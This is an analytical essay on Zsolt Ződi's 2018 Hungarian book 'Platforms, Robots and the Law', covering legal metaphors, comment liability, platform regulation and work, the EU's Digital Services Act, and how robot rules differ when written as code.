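# Zsolt Ződi's "Platforms, Robots and the Law" (2018): its argument and its reception in Hungary

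## The book and its central argument: why old legal categories stop fitting

*Platformok, robotok és a jog* ("Platforms, Robots and the Law") is a book by the Hungarian legal scholar Zsolt Ződi about the problems that online platforms, mass data collection and robots create for legal regulation. The Budapest publisher Gondolat published the 264-page book in 2018 with the subtitle "New Regulatory Challenges in the Information Society". Its central claim is that lawyers apply concepts made for older things to new technology, and that regulation goes wrong mainly because the pictures and stories behind those concepts no longer match the world.

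A search turned up no full text of the book online, so this account relies on two detailed reviews that quote it, Bartóki-Gönczy's *Ződi Zsolt: Platformok, robotok és a jog* (2018) and Gyetván's *Recenzió Ződi Zsolt „Platformok, robotok és a jog” című könyvéről* (2021). It also uses a short notice from the institute where Ződi then worked, *Platforms, robots and the Law, New Regulatory Challenges in the Information Society* (2018), and some of Ződi's later writings, which are identified as later wherever they appear.

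Ződi took a law degree at Miskolc in 1991, taught there for some years and then went into publishing. His career page at Ludovika University of Public Service, *Zsolt Ződi*, lists Wolters Kluwer Hungary from 1996 and Opten Informatics from 2010 to 2013. That makes about seventeen years, though in *Bevezetés*, the introduction to a later volume on legal technology, Ződi says he spent twenty years in electronic legal publishing. He earned a doctorate in legal informatics in 2012. When the book appeared he was a researcher at the Legal Studies Institute in Budapest and an associate professor at Corvinus University.

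The book has six chapters. The first, "Metaphors and narratives", sets out the theory. The second is about big data, meaning the mass recording of data about people and the world and the use of algorithms to profile, infer and predict from it. Chapters three and four deal with platforms, first broad ones such as Facebook and Google, then specialised marketplaces such as Uber and Airbnb. Chapter five covers artificial intelligence, robots and autonomous vehicles. The last chapter, mostly for lawyers, is about how these developments change legal scholarship and the way law is applied.

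### Metaphor and narrative

Ződi uses "metaphor" in a narrow sense, to mean projecting an offline legal construct onto something online. In a passage that Bartóki-Gönczy quotes, Ződi writes that when a new technical problem comes up, the first step in law is always to look for a metaphor.

A lawyer might call a website that carries texts written by strangers either a publisher or a host. The first label treats the website like a newspaper, whose editor read the text before it went out and could have refused it. The second treats it as something closer to a warehouse, whose keeper does not open the boxes. Each label brings a ready-made answer about liability, although neither describes the website in much detail.

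Ződi prefers "narrative" to "metaphor" because he wants to set the law's answer to each question in the book in a broader context. "Narrative" is the wider term and covers the social constructs, concepts and stories that groups of people use to make sense of a phenomenon. A narrative is a net of concepts that gives the phenomenon its place in reality. The warehouse metaphor, for instance, will convince people who already think of the internet as a way of storing and moving data, but it will puzzle people who think of it as a place where public life happens. Legal scholars had written about metaphor before. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2017), for example, has a section on its role in law and technology.

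### From data-processing machine to medium

According to Ződi, for most of the computer's history people saw it as a data-processing machine and associated it with science and the idea that experts could steer society scientifically. Lawmakers regulated it accordingly. People saw the early internet in much the same way, but with more optimism. They expected users to regulate themselves and grassroots democracy to flourish in a "brave new world".

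Near the end of the 2000s, social networks, search engines and virtual marketplaces changed how people thought about the computer. They had seen it as a "simple data-processing machine" and began to treat it as a "medium", a contrast Gyetván cites from page 53 of Ződi's book. Gyetván dates the change to about 2010. It also changed what people expected of regulation. Under the older narrative, lawmakers were supposed to carry offline rules over unchanged. Under the newer one, they also need sui generis rules, made specially for a new phenomenon instead of borrowed from an existing category. In 2018, Ződi thought such rules existed only in scattered areas.

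This history of attitudes is drawn broadly, and a historian would want more evidence than the reviews report, but one legal fact fits it well. The European Union's rules for intermediary service providers, firms that carry or store other people's content and are only conditionally liable for it, go back to the end of the 1990s. In *Platformjog*, his 2024 summary of a later book, Ződi recalls that interactive services at that time were hosted home pages, chat rooms, bulletin boards and newspaper comment sections. They passed on what users wrote and did little else. So the rules that courts were applying to Facebook in 2018 came from the earlier stage of this history.

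The turn also undermines "computer law" as a separate field. The field made sense while computers touched a separate part of life. Ződi writes that processor-based applications are now so embedded in everyday life that nobody can separate the part computers affect from the rest. Others had doubted the field for a different reason. Balogh, in *Az információs társadalom jogi keretei*, worked from the hypothesis that the traditional branches of law would suffice with suitable adjustments. Ződi's *Válasz a bírálatokra* (2025) retells a blunter argument made in 1996 by the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who compared cyberlaw to a "law of the horse": one can collect thousands of cases about horse kicks and learn nothing from them without studying the law of damages. Easterbrook saw no need for the speciality because the old doctrine seemed sound. In 2018 Ződi also gave up the speciality, but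 he argued that parts of the old doctrine were in crisis.

### Three groups of cases

Ződi sorts the effects on the legal system into three groups.

1. Clear rules already apply, but people find them less than optimal, unjust or unrealistic to enforce. Infringements of copyright and of personality rights (the rights that protect a person's reputation, image and the like) belong here.
2. An offline category seems to fit, and on a closer look it needs heavy reinterpretation. "Media" is one such category and "intermediary service provider" another. Courts struggled with the latter when they had to judge unlawful reader comments.
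3. The law has no working category at all. Ződi puts most questions of artificial intelligence and robotics here, where lawyers lack even a borrowed metaphor. He calls the result a regulatory "Wild West", in which technical progress keeps producing new blind spots.

According to Bartóki-Gönczy, Ződi describes the group of strained categories as a "crisis of the traditional legal categories" and of the metaphors and narratives behind them. The notice from his institute gives a broader version of the thesis, in which regulatory problems in general come mainly from the crisis of the narratives and metaphors behind concepts like "intermediary", "media" and "publicity".

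The broader version is harder to defend. Everyone can agree that an uploaded pirated film is an unlawful copy, and the rights holder's problem is finding the uploader and getting the film taken down. Robots raise the opposite objection, because nobody has yet found a metaphor for them that could be in crisis. The thesis best fits categories that are under strain, so those are the ones to examine.

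### Who answers for a reader's comment?

Neither review names a case on comments, so the following dispute is an example from outside the reviews, and Ződi may not discuss it in the book.

Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete (MTE), a self-regulatory body of Hungarian internet content providers, published an opinion criticising two real estate websites for misleading business practices. Anonymous readers then posted vulgar and offensive comments on MTE's site and on the news portal Index.hu. The company behind the websites sued. MTE and Index.hu said they had learnt of the complaint from the lawsuit and had removed the comments at once.

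Suppose the two sites are hosts. Tatár explains in *A tárhelyszolgáltatók körében felmerülő felelősségi kérdésekről* that a host is not liable for unlawful content that it does not know about or that it removes promptly after notice. The sites are therefore not liable while they are unaware of the comment, and they remain exempt because they delete it when the lawsuit alerts them to it. The company can still pursue the reader who wrote it, but that may not work in practice because commenters typically use nicknames that do not identify them, as Gurzó observes in *Kommentért való felelősség*.

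If the sites are publishers, they are liable for a comment as soon as it appears, because a publisher answers for the texts it lets out. Deleting the comment afterwards may limit the damage, but it doesn't remove the liability. A site can avoid liability only by reading every comment before it goes up or by closing its comment section. Gurzó quotes a serious argument for this result from a Hungarian work on personality rights. The argument is that a comment always attaches to something the site chose to publish and would not exist without the site's activity.

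The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, treated the sites much like publishers. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* (2016), the Kúria held that they were not intermediaries under the Hungarian statute, could not invoke the limited liability of hosts, and were liable for having allowed the publication. In Strasbourg, the sites argued that the traditional rules of editorial responsibility did not meet the challenges of the digital era, and that even the cost of such proceedings has a chilling effect.

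The self-regulatory body and the news portal won their case. On 2 February 2016 the Strasbourg judges found unanimously that Hungary had violated freedom of expression, as the court's registrar announced in *A self-regulatory body and an Internet news portal were not liable* (2016). According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *New Court Judgment on Intermediary Body's Liability for User Comments* (2016), news portals are not publishers of comments in the traditional sense, but they must, in principle, assume duties and responsibilities. The judges therefore did not treat them as merely passive hosts either. Voorhoof (2016) notes that this was the first test of the principles from *Delfi v. Estonia*, a 2015 judgment in which the same court had accepted a portal's liability for comments that included hate speech.

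All this fits Ződi's description of a category that looks right until someone tries to apply it. But if his 2024 summary is right, legislators had comment sections in mind, among other services, when they wrote the host rules, so the Hungarian courts were not dealing with an unforeseen invention. The sites in these cases published their own text and let strangers comment below it on the same page, and each metaphor covers only one of those activities.

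### What lawmakers can do

The three groups imply different remedies. Neither review reports a list of them from the book, but five follow readily enough from its categories.

Where clear rules exist, authorities can put more effort into enforcing them. For comments, that would mean making it easier for a company to find out who insulted it. Judges can also stretch a category that almost fits. This can happen quickly and needs no new statute, but people learn what the law requires only after going through the courts, as MTE and Index.hu did.

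Lawmakers can also write sui generis rules, for example by creating a separate legal category for sites with comments. Such sites would not be liable when a comment is posted, but they would have to run a complaints procedure with a deadline. The European Union later took this approach to platforms. The study *A közösségi média platformok jogi meghatározásának nehézségei a DSA előtt és alatt* (2024) describes how the older E-Commerce Directive could not regulate social media effectively, and how judgments of the EU's Court of Justice often revealed the directive's limits without fixing them. Legislators then adopted the Digital Services Act, which defines what a platform is.

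A fourth possibility is to build the rule into code, meaning software that directs behaviour by making actions possible or impossible. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who named law, social norms, the market and the physical constraints of a space as four ways of influencing conduct. Ződi's later chapter *A platform mint elméleti konstrukció és mint narratív keret* (2022) restates the point that code takes the place of those physical constraints in virtual space. In the 2018 book, Gyetván reports, Ződi already concludes from this that algorithms often take over the law's role, so anyone who wants to enforce the law must also create code that enforces the expected behaviour.

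In 2025, Ződi used a password to explain how technical rules differ from legal ones. Without the password, you can't get in. A legal rule exists mostly as language, and physical force comes, if at all, only after a breach and many further steps. A comment filter would work like the password. It would block an insult before anyone read it, but it would also block a harmless quotation of the insult, with no hearing beforehand.

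These remedies can be combined. *Kódokba zárt jog* (Ződi, 2019) describes a revised EU directive that still treated video-sharing platforms as intermediaries in law but changed the duties attached to that category. The platforms had no duty of constant monitoring, but they had to make sure that users followed certain rules on harmful content.

Finally, lawmakers can wait. Ződi warns that in a public sphere driven by social media, politicians often feel forced to react to every new phenomenon, which frequently leads to hurried legislation and ill-considered state intervention in markets. Gyetván finds a related passage in the last chapter, about lawyers who experience the demand for regulation as an impulse they cannot hold back. A remark on page 25 also supports waiting, since the field changes so fast that a researcher may have only press articles to go on, and a parliament drafting legislation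 at the same time is unlikely to know much more.

While legislators wait, however, other people make the decisions. Ződi is rather severe about this in his 2024 summary, where he writes that the founders of the big American platforms took no interest in the social and legal consequences of their projects, and that it became obvious only ten or fifteen years later that the lack of regulation was untenable. This is compatible with objecting to hasty legislation, since one can do that without wanting endless delay. But the reviews report no test for when a legislator has waited long enough.

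### Metaphors, interests and enforcement

A sceptic could say that metaphors are decoration. Categories fail when business interests shift or enforcement breaks down, and lawyers blame the wording afterwards.

The comment dispute is good evidence against the sceptic. If the parties, the words and the prompt deletion had all been the same but the defendant had been labelled a "host" instead of a "publisher", there would have been no liability. Ződi's 2024 summary gives another example, from competition law. The concept of a relevant market was built around prices, so authorities found it hard to define one for services that are free to users. As a result, the large platforms bought several hundred companies while most authorities had no say.

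Still, the history of the host rules gives the sceptic some support. Ződi himself says that legislators mainly wanted to move liability from the emerging internet providers onto their users. That was a decision to protect a young industry. If a provider kept behaving exactly like a warehouse and became one of the largest companies in the world, the warehouse metaphor would still fit, but the reason for protecting the provider would be gone.

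Ződi's three reasons why platforms do not fit the host category divide in the same way. The first is that platforms handle content actively, mostly by algorithm, doing something between storing and editing it, so the picture of a host as a warehouse does fail. The second is that they gather far more data about their users, and the third is that the largest have strong network effects and have changed the structure of the public sphere. These last two are facts about power and harm, which a better metaphor would not change. The enormous fines in data protection, consumer protection and competition law, which Ződi counts as signs of crisis, do not settle much either. A fine may equally show that an authority found the old rule perfectly applicable and that the company had found it profitable to break. Ződi concedes that these fields do not share a single failed category.

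The sceptic's choice between interests and metaphors is partly a false one, because interests also work through metaphors. In the 2022 chapter Ződi follows the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie in tracing the present use of "platform" to Google's purchase of YouTube in 2006. Google gradually replaced "website", "service", "forum" and "community" with "platform" in its marketing, as part of a wider effort to create favourable conditions for itself. Ződi adds that the name given to a technology still in the making influences how people later regulate it. If so, a legal category can rest on a metaphor that one of the regulated companies helped to choose. But the company does not keep control of the metaphor. "Platform" became common in EU policy papers only in 2015 and 2016, when it was already losing its positive connotations.

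## Big data and platforms: what the book says the law fails to grasp

Ződi discusses big data in the second chapter, before he turns to particular services. According to Bartóki-Gönczy, he treats it as a narrative of its own. Ződi writes that big data could in principle affect almost any area (p. 73, quoted by Gyetván). He considers it mainly in terms of fundamental rights, and he worries less about the quantity of data than about the new methods of analysing it. Gyetván notes that the chapter gives little detail on how states handle personal data, which narrows the picture somewhat.

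The chapter presents eight dangers, of which Bartóki-Gönczy names four. Boundless data collection and profiling are older problems that big data has made worse. Big data itself gave rise to several discriminatory practices and to re-identification, which means working out whose records are in an anonymised database. *Jog és jogtudomány a Big Data korában* (Ződi, 2017) had already covered much of the same material, with examples.

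The best-known example concerns the American retailer Target, which used shopping habits to predict what its customers would want. In Ződi's telling, its algorithm identified a 16-year-old girl as pregnant, and the company sent her a letter of congratulation and a catalogue of baby products, which her father opened. Under data protection law, the usual question is whether a customer agreed to hand over a piece of data, but the girl had never told Target she was pregnant. The company inferred it from individually harmless purchases, and a rule about collecting data does not easily cover a fact that the company produced itself.

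Re-identification undermines the legal categories more seriously. In 2006 the internet company AOL released an anonymised database of search queries for research. People soon identified one user, a 62-year-old woman named Thelma Arnold. Lawyers had treated anonymisation as a reliable way to turn personal data into non-personal data, but cases like this one show that whether a record is anonymous depends on what other records someone can compare it with.

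On discrimination, the article describes companies that know so much about their customers' lives that they can exclude whole social groups, or set individual prices, which only a salesperson could do before. Ződi gives Uber as an example of individual pricing, but it isn't a very good one. He explains later in the article that Uber's "surge" prices follow supply and demand at a given moment, so they aren't fitted to one person's profile.

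One response to all this would be to enforce the old principles strictly. Firms would have to obtain consent for everything, use data only for the purpose they collected it for, and never combine databases. Ződi accepts that this is possible in theory, but he objects that it would strip big data of its economic value, and he doubts that any individual can still control the amount of data that exists about them. He takes the benefits seriously, including experiments on huge datasets and comparisons between public services whose quality is otherwise hard to measure. In the book, too, he says that one of the greatest difficulties is that the good and bad effects arrive together and are hard to separate.

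Ződi was therefore cool towards the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016. Its rules on automated decisions let people ask for human intervention and for an account of the logic behind a decision. In 2017 he expected companies to find these rules hard to follow and to give up on new services because of them. In *Algoritmikus menedzsment a platformmunka világában*, Ződi (2022) wrote that the rules had so far been dormant but were likely to matter more and more for platforms.

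Several readers of the 2017 article told Ződi that most of these problems also arise with ordinary statistics. He agreed that the mathematics is similar, but said that data now accumulate continuously without anyone planning a survey and cover far more of life, and that a great many private organisations hold them. He also admitted that nobody knew whether the frightening predictions were isolated cases partly due to chance, which weakens the Target story as evidence.

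In another, deliberately absurd example, Ződi supposes that black-haired men of thirty who are 190 centimetres tall and take a size 46 shoe turn out to be very likely to commit violent crimes. The authorities would be tempted at least to watch such men, and would have to justify doing so by citing a shoe size that has nothing to do with the measure. More accurate predictions would strengthen the temptation, so accuracy would not remove the problem of rights.

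### Two kinds of platform

The third chapter begins with the choice of the word "platform". Gyetván reports that Ződi mainly points to how new the usage is. Around 2010 the word did not yet have its present meaning, and the OECD wrote about "internet intermediaries" instead. Ződi's definition suggests another reason for preferring the new word. He defines platforms (p. 103, quoted in Joó 2024, *Korkép az online óriásplatformok és keresőprogramok problematikájáról*) as websites that connect people with other people or with resources through algorithm-driven flows of data, and that have enough users for a measurable social effect. A company that merely provides an internet connection is an intermediary but not a platform in this sense, because it doesn't steer anybody towards anything.

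The word is much older, as Ződi recounts in his 2022 chapter on its history. It entered English in the 16th century, meaning both a raised surface and a plan or model. In 1992 a book on product development applied it to core products from which a manufacturer derives others, as Sony derived several hundred versions of the Walkman from three basic ones. Software companies then opened their platforms to outside developers, and games consoles brought in users as well. Lawmakers were late to adopt the word. The GDPR, drafted between about 2009 and 2015, does not contain it, although the growth of social networking was one of the main problems that led to the regulation. In 2018 the revised directive on video-sharing platforms made "platform" a legal term in one field, for services that organise users' videos, for instance by algorithm, but have no editorial responsibility for them.

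Ződi divides platforms into horizontal and vertical ones (pp. 108–109, cited by Gyetván). Horizontal platforms address a broad public, while vertical platforms are specialised in some way and attract a narrower one. Bartóki-Gönczy adds that a vertical platform belongs to one part of social life, such as accommodation, transport, health or catering, and that the book deals only with those that work as virtual marketplaces. Gyetván considers this division the most original thing in the book.

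Some platforms are hard to classify as horizontal or vertical because the division depends on both the size of the public and the range of activities. Bartóki-Gönczy counts Amazon, which has an enormous public, as horizontal, but concedes that not all of the book's findings about Facebook and Google hold for it. Amazon is also a marketplace, and the notice from Ződi's institute lists marketplaces among the vertical platforms. YouTube is another of Bartóki-Gönczy's exceptions. Its public is as broad as any, but people mostly go there to watch videos. Gyetván remarks that if Google is taken as the most general service of all, the division really has three parts. In the 2022 chapter, Ződi notes that large platforms keep extending their business into new areas, so a vertical platform may not remain vertical.

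Ződi would probably have done better to classify platforms by what people do on them than by their breadth. A legal classification can be useful even when its boundaries are unclear, as long as its categories should have different rules. The problems on Facebook and Google are largely about what people get to see and say, while those on Uber and Airbnb are about prices, work and who bears the risk. Amazon belongs mostly with Uber and Airbnb, regardless of its size.

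### Social media in the host's category

Gyetván finds the gap between legal narrative and reality most obvious in social media. The law treats a social network as an intermediary service provider, a description that stopped being accurate years ago.

Nagy and Polyák (2018), in *Az internetes forgalomirányító szolgáltatók működésének alapjogi vonatkozásai*, show why neither familiar label fits search engines and social networks. They produce no content of their own and do not judge the quality of each item in advance, so "publisher" describes them poorly. Yet Facebook fills a user's news feed based on their earlier interactions, Google takes earlier searches into account when it ranks results, and such services also filter, block and delete content. Nagy and Polyák mention that the head of the British media regulator thought Facebook and Google might even count as publishers.

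A news feed might show a defamatory post to a hundred thousand people because similar posts have held their attention before. As in the comment dispute, the law could treat the network as a host or as a publisher. As a host, it would have the same exemption however many people saw the post, while as a publisher it would have to check millions of posts in advance. Neither category was designed for automated ranking, which made the post harmful on this scale.

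The host category also does little to help a user whose lawful post the network has deleted. As Nagy and Polyák explain, treaties on freedom of expression bind states, but the network deletes posts under a private contract it wrote. It treats its algorithms as trade secrets, so outsiders can't check how they work. Nagy and Polyák argue that states have a positive duty to protect free expression here too, though they add that these companies sometimes protect users by refusing the demands of undemocratic governments. The book seems to offer less on remedies. Gyetván finds that its subsection on the EU's platform policy only describes the policy in general terms.

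### An Uber driver and an Airbnb host

Ződi discusses unfair market conduct, consumer protection and labour law in the chapter on vertical platforms. Gyetván traces all three to the platforms' position of power. The reviews contain no worked examples, so the ones below rely partly on Ződi's articles.

An Uber driver competes with taxi drivers who need a licence and may have to charge an official fare, while Uber's prices rise and fall with demand. Ződi notes in the book (p. 169) that Hungary and several other countries banned the service outright. In the article on platform work, he observes that the arguments for such bans often had nothing to do with the workers, and that demand-based pricing clashed with official fares. A ban protects licensed competitors but doesn't reduce a platform's power over the businesses that depend on it. An Airbnb host who drops from the first page of results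 to the tenth will lose bookings without having broken any rule, and may never find out why.

Consumer law assumes a trader on one side and a consumer on the other. On an accommodation platform, though, the host may be a private person letting a spare room, while the platform presents itself as a go-between, so a guest who finds the room filthy has to work out which of them owes a refund. Ződi argues that a platform gathers so much data about users on both sides that it can imitate a market and keep adjusting it to its own advantage. A ride-hailing passenger, for example, sees the fare but cannot tell how the platform set it.

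Labour law is the most difficult of the three, and the 2022 article's discussion of it goes well beyond what the reviews report from the book. Drivers own their cars and decide when to work, which suggests that they are independent contractors. But the app records every journey from the moment they log in, it may penalise them for not following its instructions, and drivers with better ratings get more work.

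Ződi describes how courts tried to fit this into the existing categories. Californian judges had used an eleven-factor test from 1989, under which he thinks platforms would typically not be employers. In *O'Connor v. Uber* (2015) the court declined to apply it rigidly and stressed that Uber would have no revenue without its drivers. The later *Dynamex* case replaced the test with a presumption of employment. To rebut it, a company must show that it does not direct the worker, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker regularly runs an independent business of the same kind. A taxi platform can therefore have an accountant who is a contractor, but not a driver who is one. The UK's Supreme Court also decided in favour of Uber drivers in 2021. But the EU's Court of Justice regarded a courier for the parcel company Yodel as a contractor, because such couriers could send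 a substitute, turn down jobs and work for competitors.

Ződi's complaint is that all these courts were answering too narrow a question. He names three features that together set platform work apart:

- The relationship has three sides, and the customer changes with every job, so the usual functions of an employer may be split between the platform and the customer.
- An algorithm organises the work. It replaces the boss and also creates the setting in which the work takes place.
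- Network effects, through which a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, make it hard for workers to leave for a rival.

A driver who wins the case gets a minimum wage and rest periods under labour law, while one who loses gets neither. But labour law developed around factory work and is of little help with how a rating system distributes rides. Ződi concludes that labour law should be only one part of the solution.

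Many labour lawyers disagree. Ződi cites the American scholar Matthew Finkin, who compares platform work to the old practice of hiring people to make garments and toys at home. This saved employers the cost of buildings and machines, and let them order only as much work as they could sell. Ződi replies that no algorithm controlled those workers. His own account of call centres in the 1990s, where computers recorded operators' every move, shows that close control by machine is older than platforms. But the operators had a human employer and a fixed workplace, and his argument depends on the combination of features.

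Bartóki-Gönczy reports that the book outlines a possible way to regulate vertical platforms, but does not describe it. It is therefore unclear whether Ződi already had something like the 2022 argument in mind.

### The EU's rules since 2018

The EU passed its main platform laws after 2018, so Ződi could not have made the following comparison in *Platformok, robotok és a jog*.

One of the first, a 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users, was meant for people such as Airbnb hosts who run a business. It required platforms to state the main parameters of their rankings and explain why some counted more than others, but not to publish the algorithm. Ződi points out that its operative text still used the term "online intermediation services" instead of "platform".

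The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in October 2022 and which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the intermediary category. It defines an online platform as a host that also disseminates its users' content to the public, and a host is still an intermediary with conditional liability. The platform's basic liability for the defamatory post is therefore unchanged. But platforms must now report on their moderation, including the automated tools they use, disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, and let users contest removals. The DSA thus regulates ranking and deletion, which the host category ignored, by adding separate duties rather than replacing the category. This supports Ződi's view that the old concepts were not enough, but counts against any suggestion that lawmakers had to abandon them.

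The EU did not adopt Ződi's division of platforms into horizontal and vertical either. The heaviest duties depend on size and begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a marketplace and a social network can fall into the same class. As Joó notes, very large search engines have their own class. This is close to Gyetván's suggestion of a third type for Google. The EU's Court of Justice also classified Uber and Airbnb, the two standard examples of a vertical platform, differently. It held in 2017 that Uber's service connecting passengers with non-professional drivers was a transport service, and in 2019 that Airbnb's was an information society service, the wider class to which intermediaries belong.

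The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, is nearer to Ződi's later argument. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive first extends the old category of employment. Where the facts point to direction and control, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to disprove it. The directive then adds rules on algorithmic management, many of which also protect people who are not employees. Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decision-making, and a human must make any decision to close an account.

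Ződi had welcomed this second part in his article on the 2021 proposal, but criticised the Commission for still making employment status the main solution. He also doubted whether rights to transparency and human review would work, since nobody had yet tried them in a real dispute. He wondered what explanation of a machine's decision would ever satisfy a platform worker.

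## Robots, artificial intelligence and the work of lawyers

The book's fifth chapter, which Gyetván thinks may be the hardest one to take in, covers three nested categories. Artificial intelligence is the widest, robots are artificial intelligence with a physical body, and autonomous vehicles are one kind of robot. A program that trades shares would then be artificial intelligence but not a robot. A paper by Ződi from the following year, however, treats "robots" and "AI" as synonyms.

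According to Bartóki-Gönczy, Ződi defines the terms and then reconstructs the narratives surrounding the regulation of robots. He then goes through the rules on self-driving cars that some legal systems already had in 2018, though neither review describes these rules. Gyetván mentions some of the chapter's questions: whether a robot has a personality or resembles a human being, whether an automated car may enter open traffic at all, and how such cars will change the law. The book leaves many of these questions open, and Ződi explored them further in 2019, in the paper and in two talks.

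### Asimov's laws and the robo-adviser

Ződi gave one of the talks on 5 June 2019, with slides titled *Robotjog?* ("Robot law?") (2019). He argued that robotics needs regulation, but not the kind Isaac Asimov imagined or the kind in force. He also argued that rules for people and code for machines differ in nature, and that this will cause all sorts of trouble. His third thesis was that sectoral rules will concentrate on the risks of each field, and that there will be no single robot law.

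The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not harm a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Ződi objects that these laws are too general to be useful in practice and that they are already untrue. He doesn't explain the second objection, but he lists warfare among the fields for robot law, and a robot weapon that obeyed the first law could not be used to harm people.

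Ződi criticises an existing rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Ződi asked his audience to imagine a client who entrusts money to a robo-adviser, a program that invests on the client's behalf. He asked how detailed an account the adviser must give of the parameters behind its decisions, and what it would mean for the client to ask for a human at any time or to express a view. He called this plainly absurd and compared it to the demand, supposedly made of car owners in the early 20th century, that a man with a flag walk in front of their cars.

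The example does show that Article 22 suits single decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, better than a stream of small ones. If the program sells a fund at 10:02 and the client objects at noon, a human reviewer can't undo the sale. But the words "at any time" are Ződi's and do not appear in Article 22. A reviewer could also check whether the program had put a cautious pensioner into risky shares, so human review is more useful than the comparison with walking in front of a car suggests.

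### Law in words and law in code

In *What Will Robot Laws Look Like?* (2019), Ződi bases his second thesis on the contrast between language and software that he later illustrated with the password. A program is a causal arrangement fixed in advance, and engineers could in principle build any program as hardware. A programmer who writes a rule for a robot therefore determines what the robot will do, not what it ought to do. Ződi concludes that the difference between "is" and "ought" disappears in code.

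He illustrates this with the road sign that warns of falling rocks. A human driver who sees it slows down and watches the road more closely. A driverless car already scans the road continuously, so Ződi thinks it makes no sense to tell its software to drive "more carefully", but it does make sense to tell it to slow to 30 km/h within two seconds. Once only driverless cars use the roads, he expects electronic signals to replace the highway code. Pictures would remain only to show passengers why the car has slowed down.

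The sign can still be of some use to software. A car has to work out whether a grey patch ahead is a shadow or a stone, and a warning of rocks justifies braking on weaker evidence. Since 2019, engineers have also built systems on language models, which accept instructions in ordinary language. Such a model may misread an instruction or fail to follow it, so a written rule controls it less reliably than a password controls access. But Ződi's claim that code is the only way to control a robot now looks too simple.

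Ződi predicts that the difference between law and code will lead to a double or even triple system of norms. People can consider only a handful of circumstances in a decision, while a machine can weigh thousands, and lawmakers will find it hard to resist using that capacity. The version for machines will be code full of variables and formulas. Lawyers will need another version, still complicated, to handle complaints and decide disputes. Ordinary citizens may get a third, like the pictograms that the Creative Commons movement uses to sum up long copyright licences. For instance, a crossed-out dollar sign means that nobody may use the work commercially.

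Suppose a driverless car's code sets its speed on a bend at 43 km/h, based on fog, tyre wear and traffic, and the car hits a cyclist. The lawyers' version of the rule requires a speed suited to the conditions, and the passenger has seen only a symbol for fog. If the court applies the lawyers' version, it may find the speed unlawful even though the car followed its code. If it applies the code, the cyclist loses because of a rule that no cyclist could have read. Ződi asks in his slides what the basis for litigation would be in such a system, but leaves the question open.

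The code may also keep changing. Ződi takes the idea of "dynamic rules" from the American scholars John McGinnis and Steven Wasick, who describe rules that adjust automatically when prescribed formulas are applied to new facts. An example would be a speed limit that falls by a set amount as rainfall increases. People want rules they can foresee, but machines don't need stability, so Ződi would let them adapt as long as they stick to certain high-level standards. The rainfall formula is fairly harmless, because a parliament can debate it and a driver can look it up. Algorithms that train themselves or learn from one another are more troubling, since people may no longer be able to understand their rules. The slides also raise a problem of legitimacy, because political communities already have almost no control over many technical rules, and large multinational companies own most of the code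 that organises people's lives.

Ződi also thinks that very detailed rules could undermine the sense of justice. Courts should decide each case on its own circumstances but also treat like cases alike. Many cases are alike when only five circumstances matter, whereas hardly any two are when five thousand do. Mathematical methods can sort cases into clusters, but then someone must state in numbers which differences count.

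In a talk in Győr on 7 March 2019, which Lea Pődör summarised in *A mesterséges intelligencia és a jog* (2019), Ződi raised another problem that values cause for code. The Moral Machine, an online test from MIT, asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The answers varied by culture, and people in the East gave more weight to older people's lives, so no single code could settle such dilemmas for the whole world.

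### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Ződi thinks a new profession of "legal knowledge engineers" may replace programmers in translating legal rules into code. As evidence that this work is hard even for simple rules, he cites an American experiment in which Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers gave them speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a dataset of realistic speed limits. One group had to implement the letter of the law. Another worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The students had two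 weeks to write their programs and did not collaborate. Each program issued mock tickets for the same drive of about an hour.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The students had to decide what counts as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a car that stays above the limit for a minute has committed one violation or sixty. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin, as police officers usually do, because on hills the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that they all said no, except one who would agree if she could build in a secret exception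 for herself.

Ződi correctly infers that the programmers interpreted the rules and the facts very differently. But they were students without legal training, filling gaps that a legislator could have filled in a sentence or two. An instruction to count consecutive readings as one offence, and to ignore anything less than five miles an hour over the limit, would probably have removed much of the variation. The researchers recommended common standards and open code, and warned against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors. The difficulty of translating the rule into code seems to be a smaller problem than the fact that programmers end up making law when they do it.

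Hartzog pointed out that a programmer has to predict the circumstances beforehand, while police officers and judges can use their discretion after the event. A better specification would not solve this problem.

Translating code back into language may be harder still. People want reasons for decisions that affect them, and Ződi thinks giving reasons is closer to telling a story than to deriving a conclusion. He cites Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man who could not examine the software that had rated him a high risk. Ződi overstates the software's role when he writes that it sent Loomis to prison, since a judge passed the sentence after taking the score into account. The example still supports his point, because the judge, who could explain the sentence, could not explain the score.

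### Is there really no category for robots?

The Hungarian Civil Code does not fit well with the book's claim that the law has no working category, or even a borrowed metaphor, for most questions about robots.

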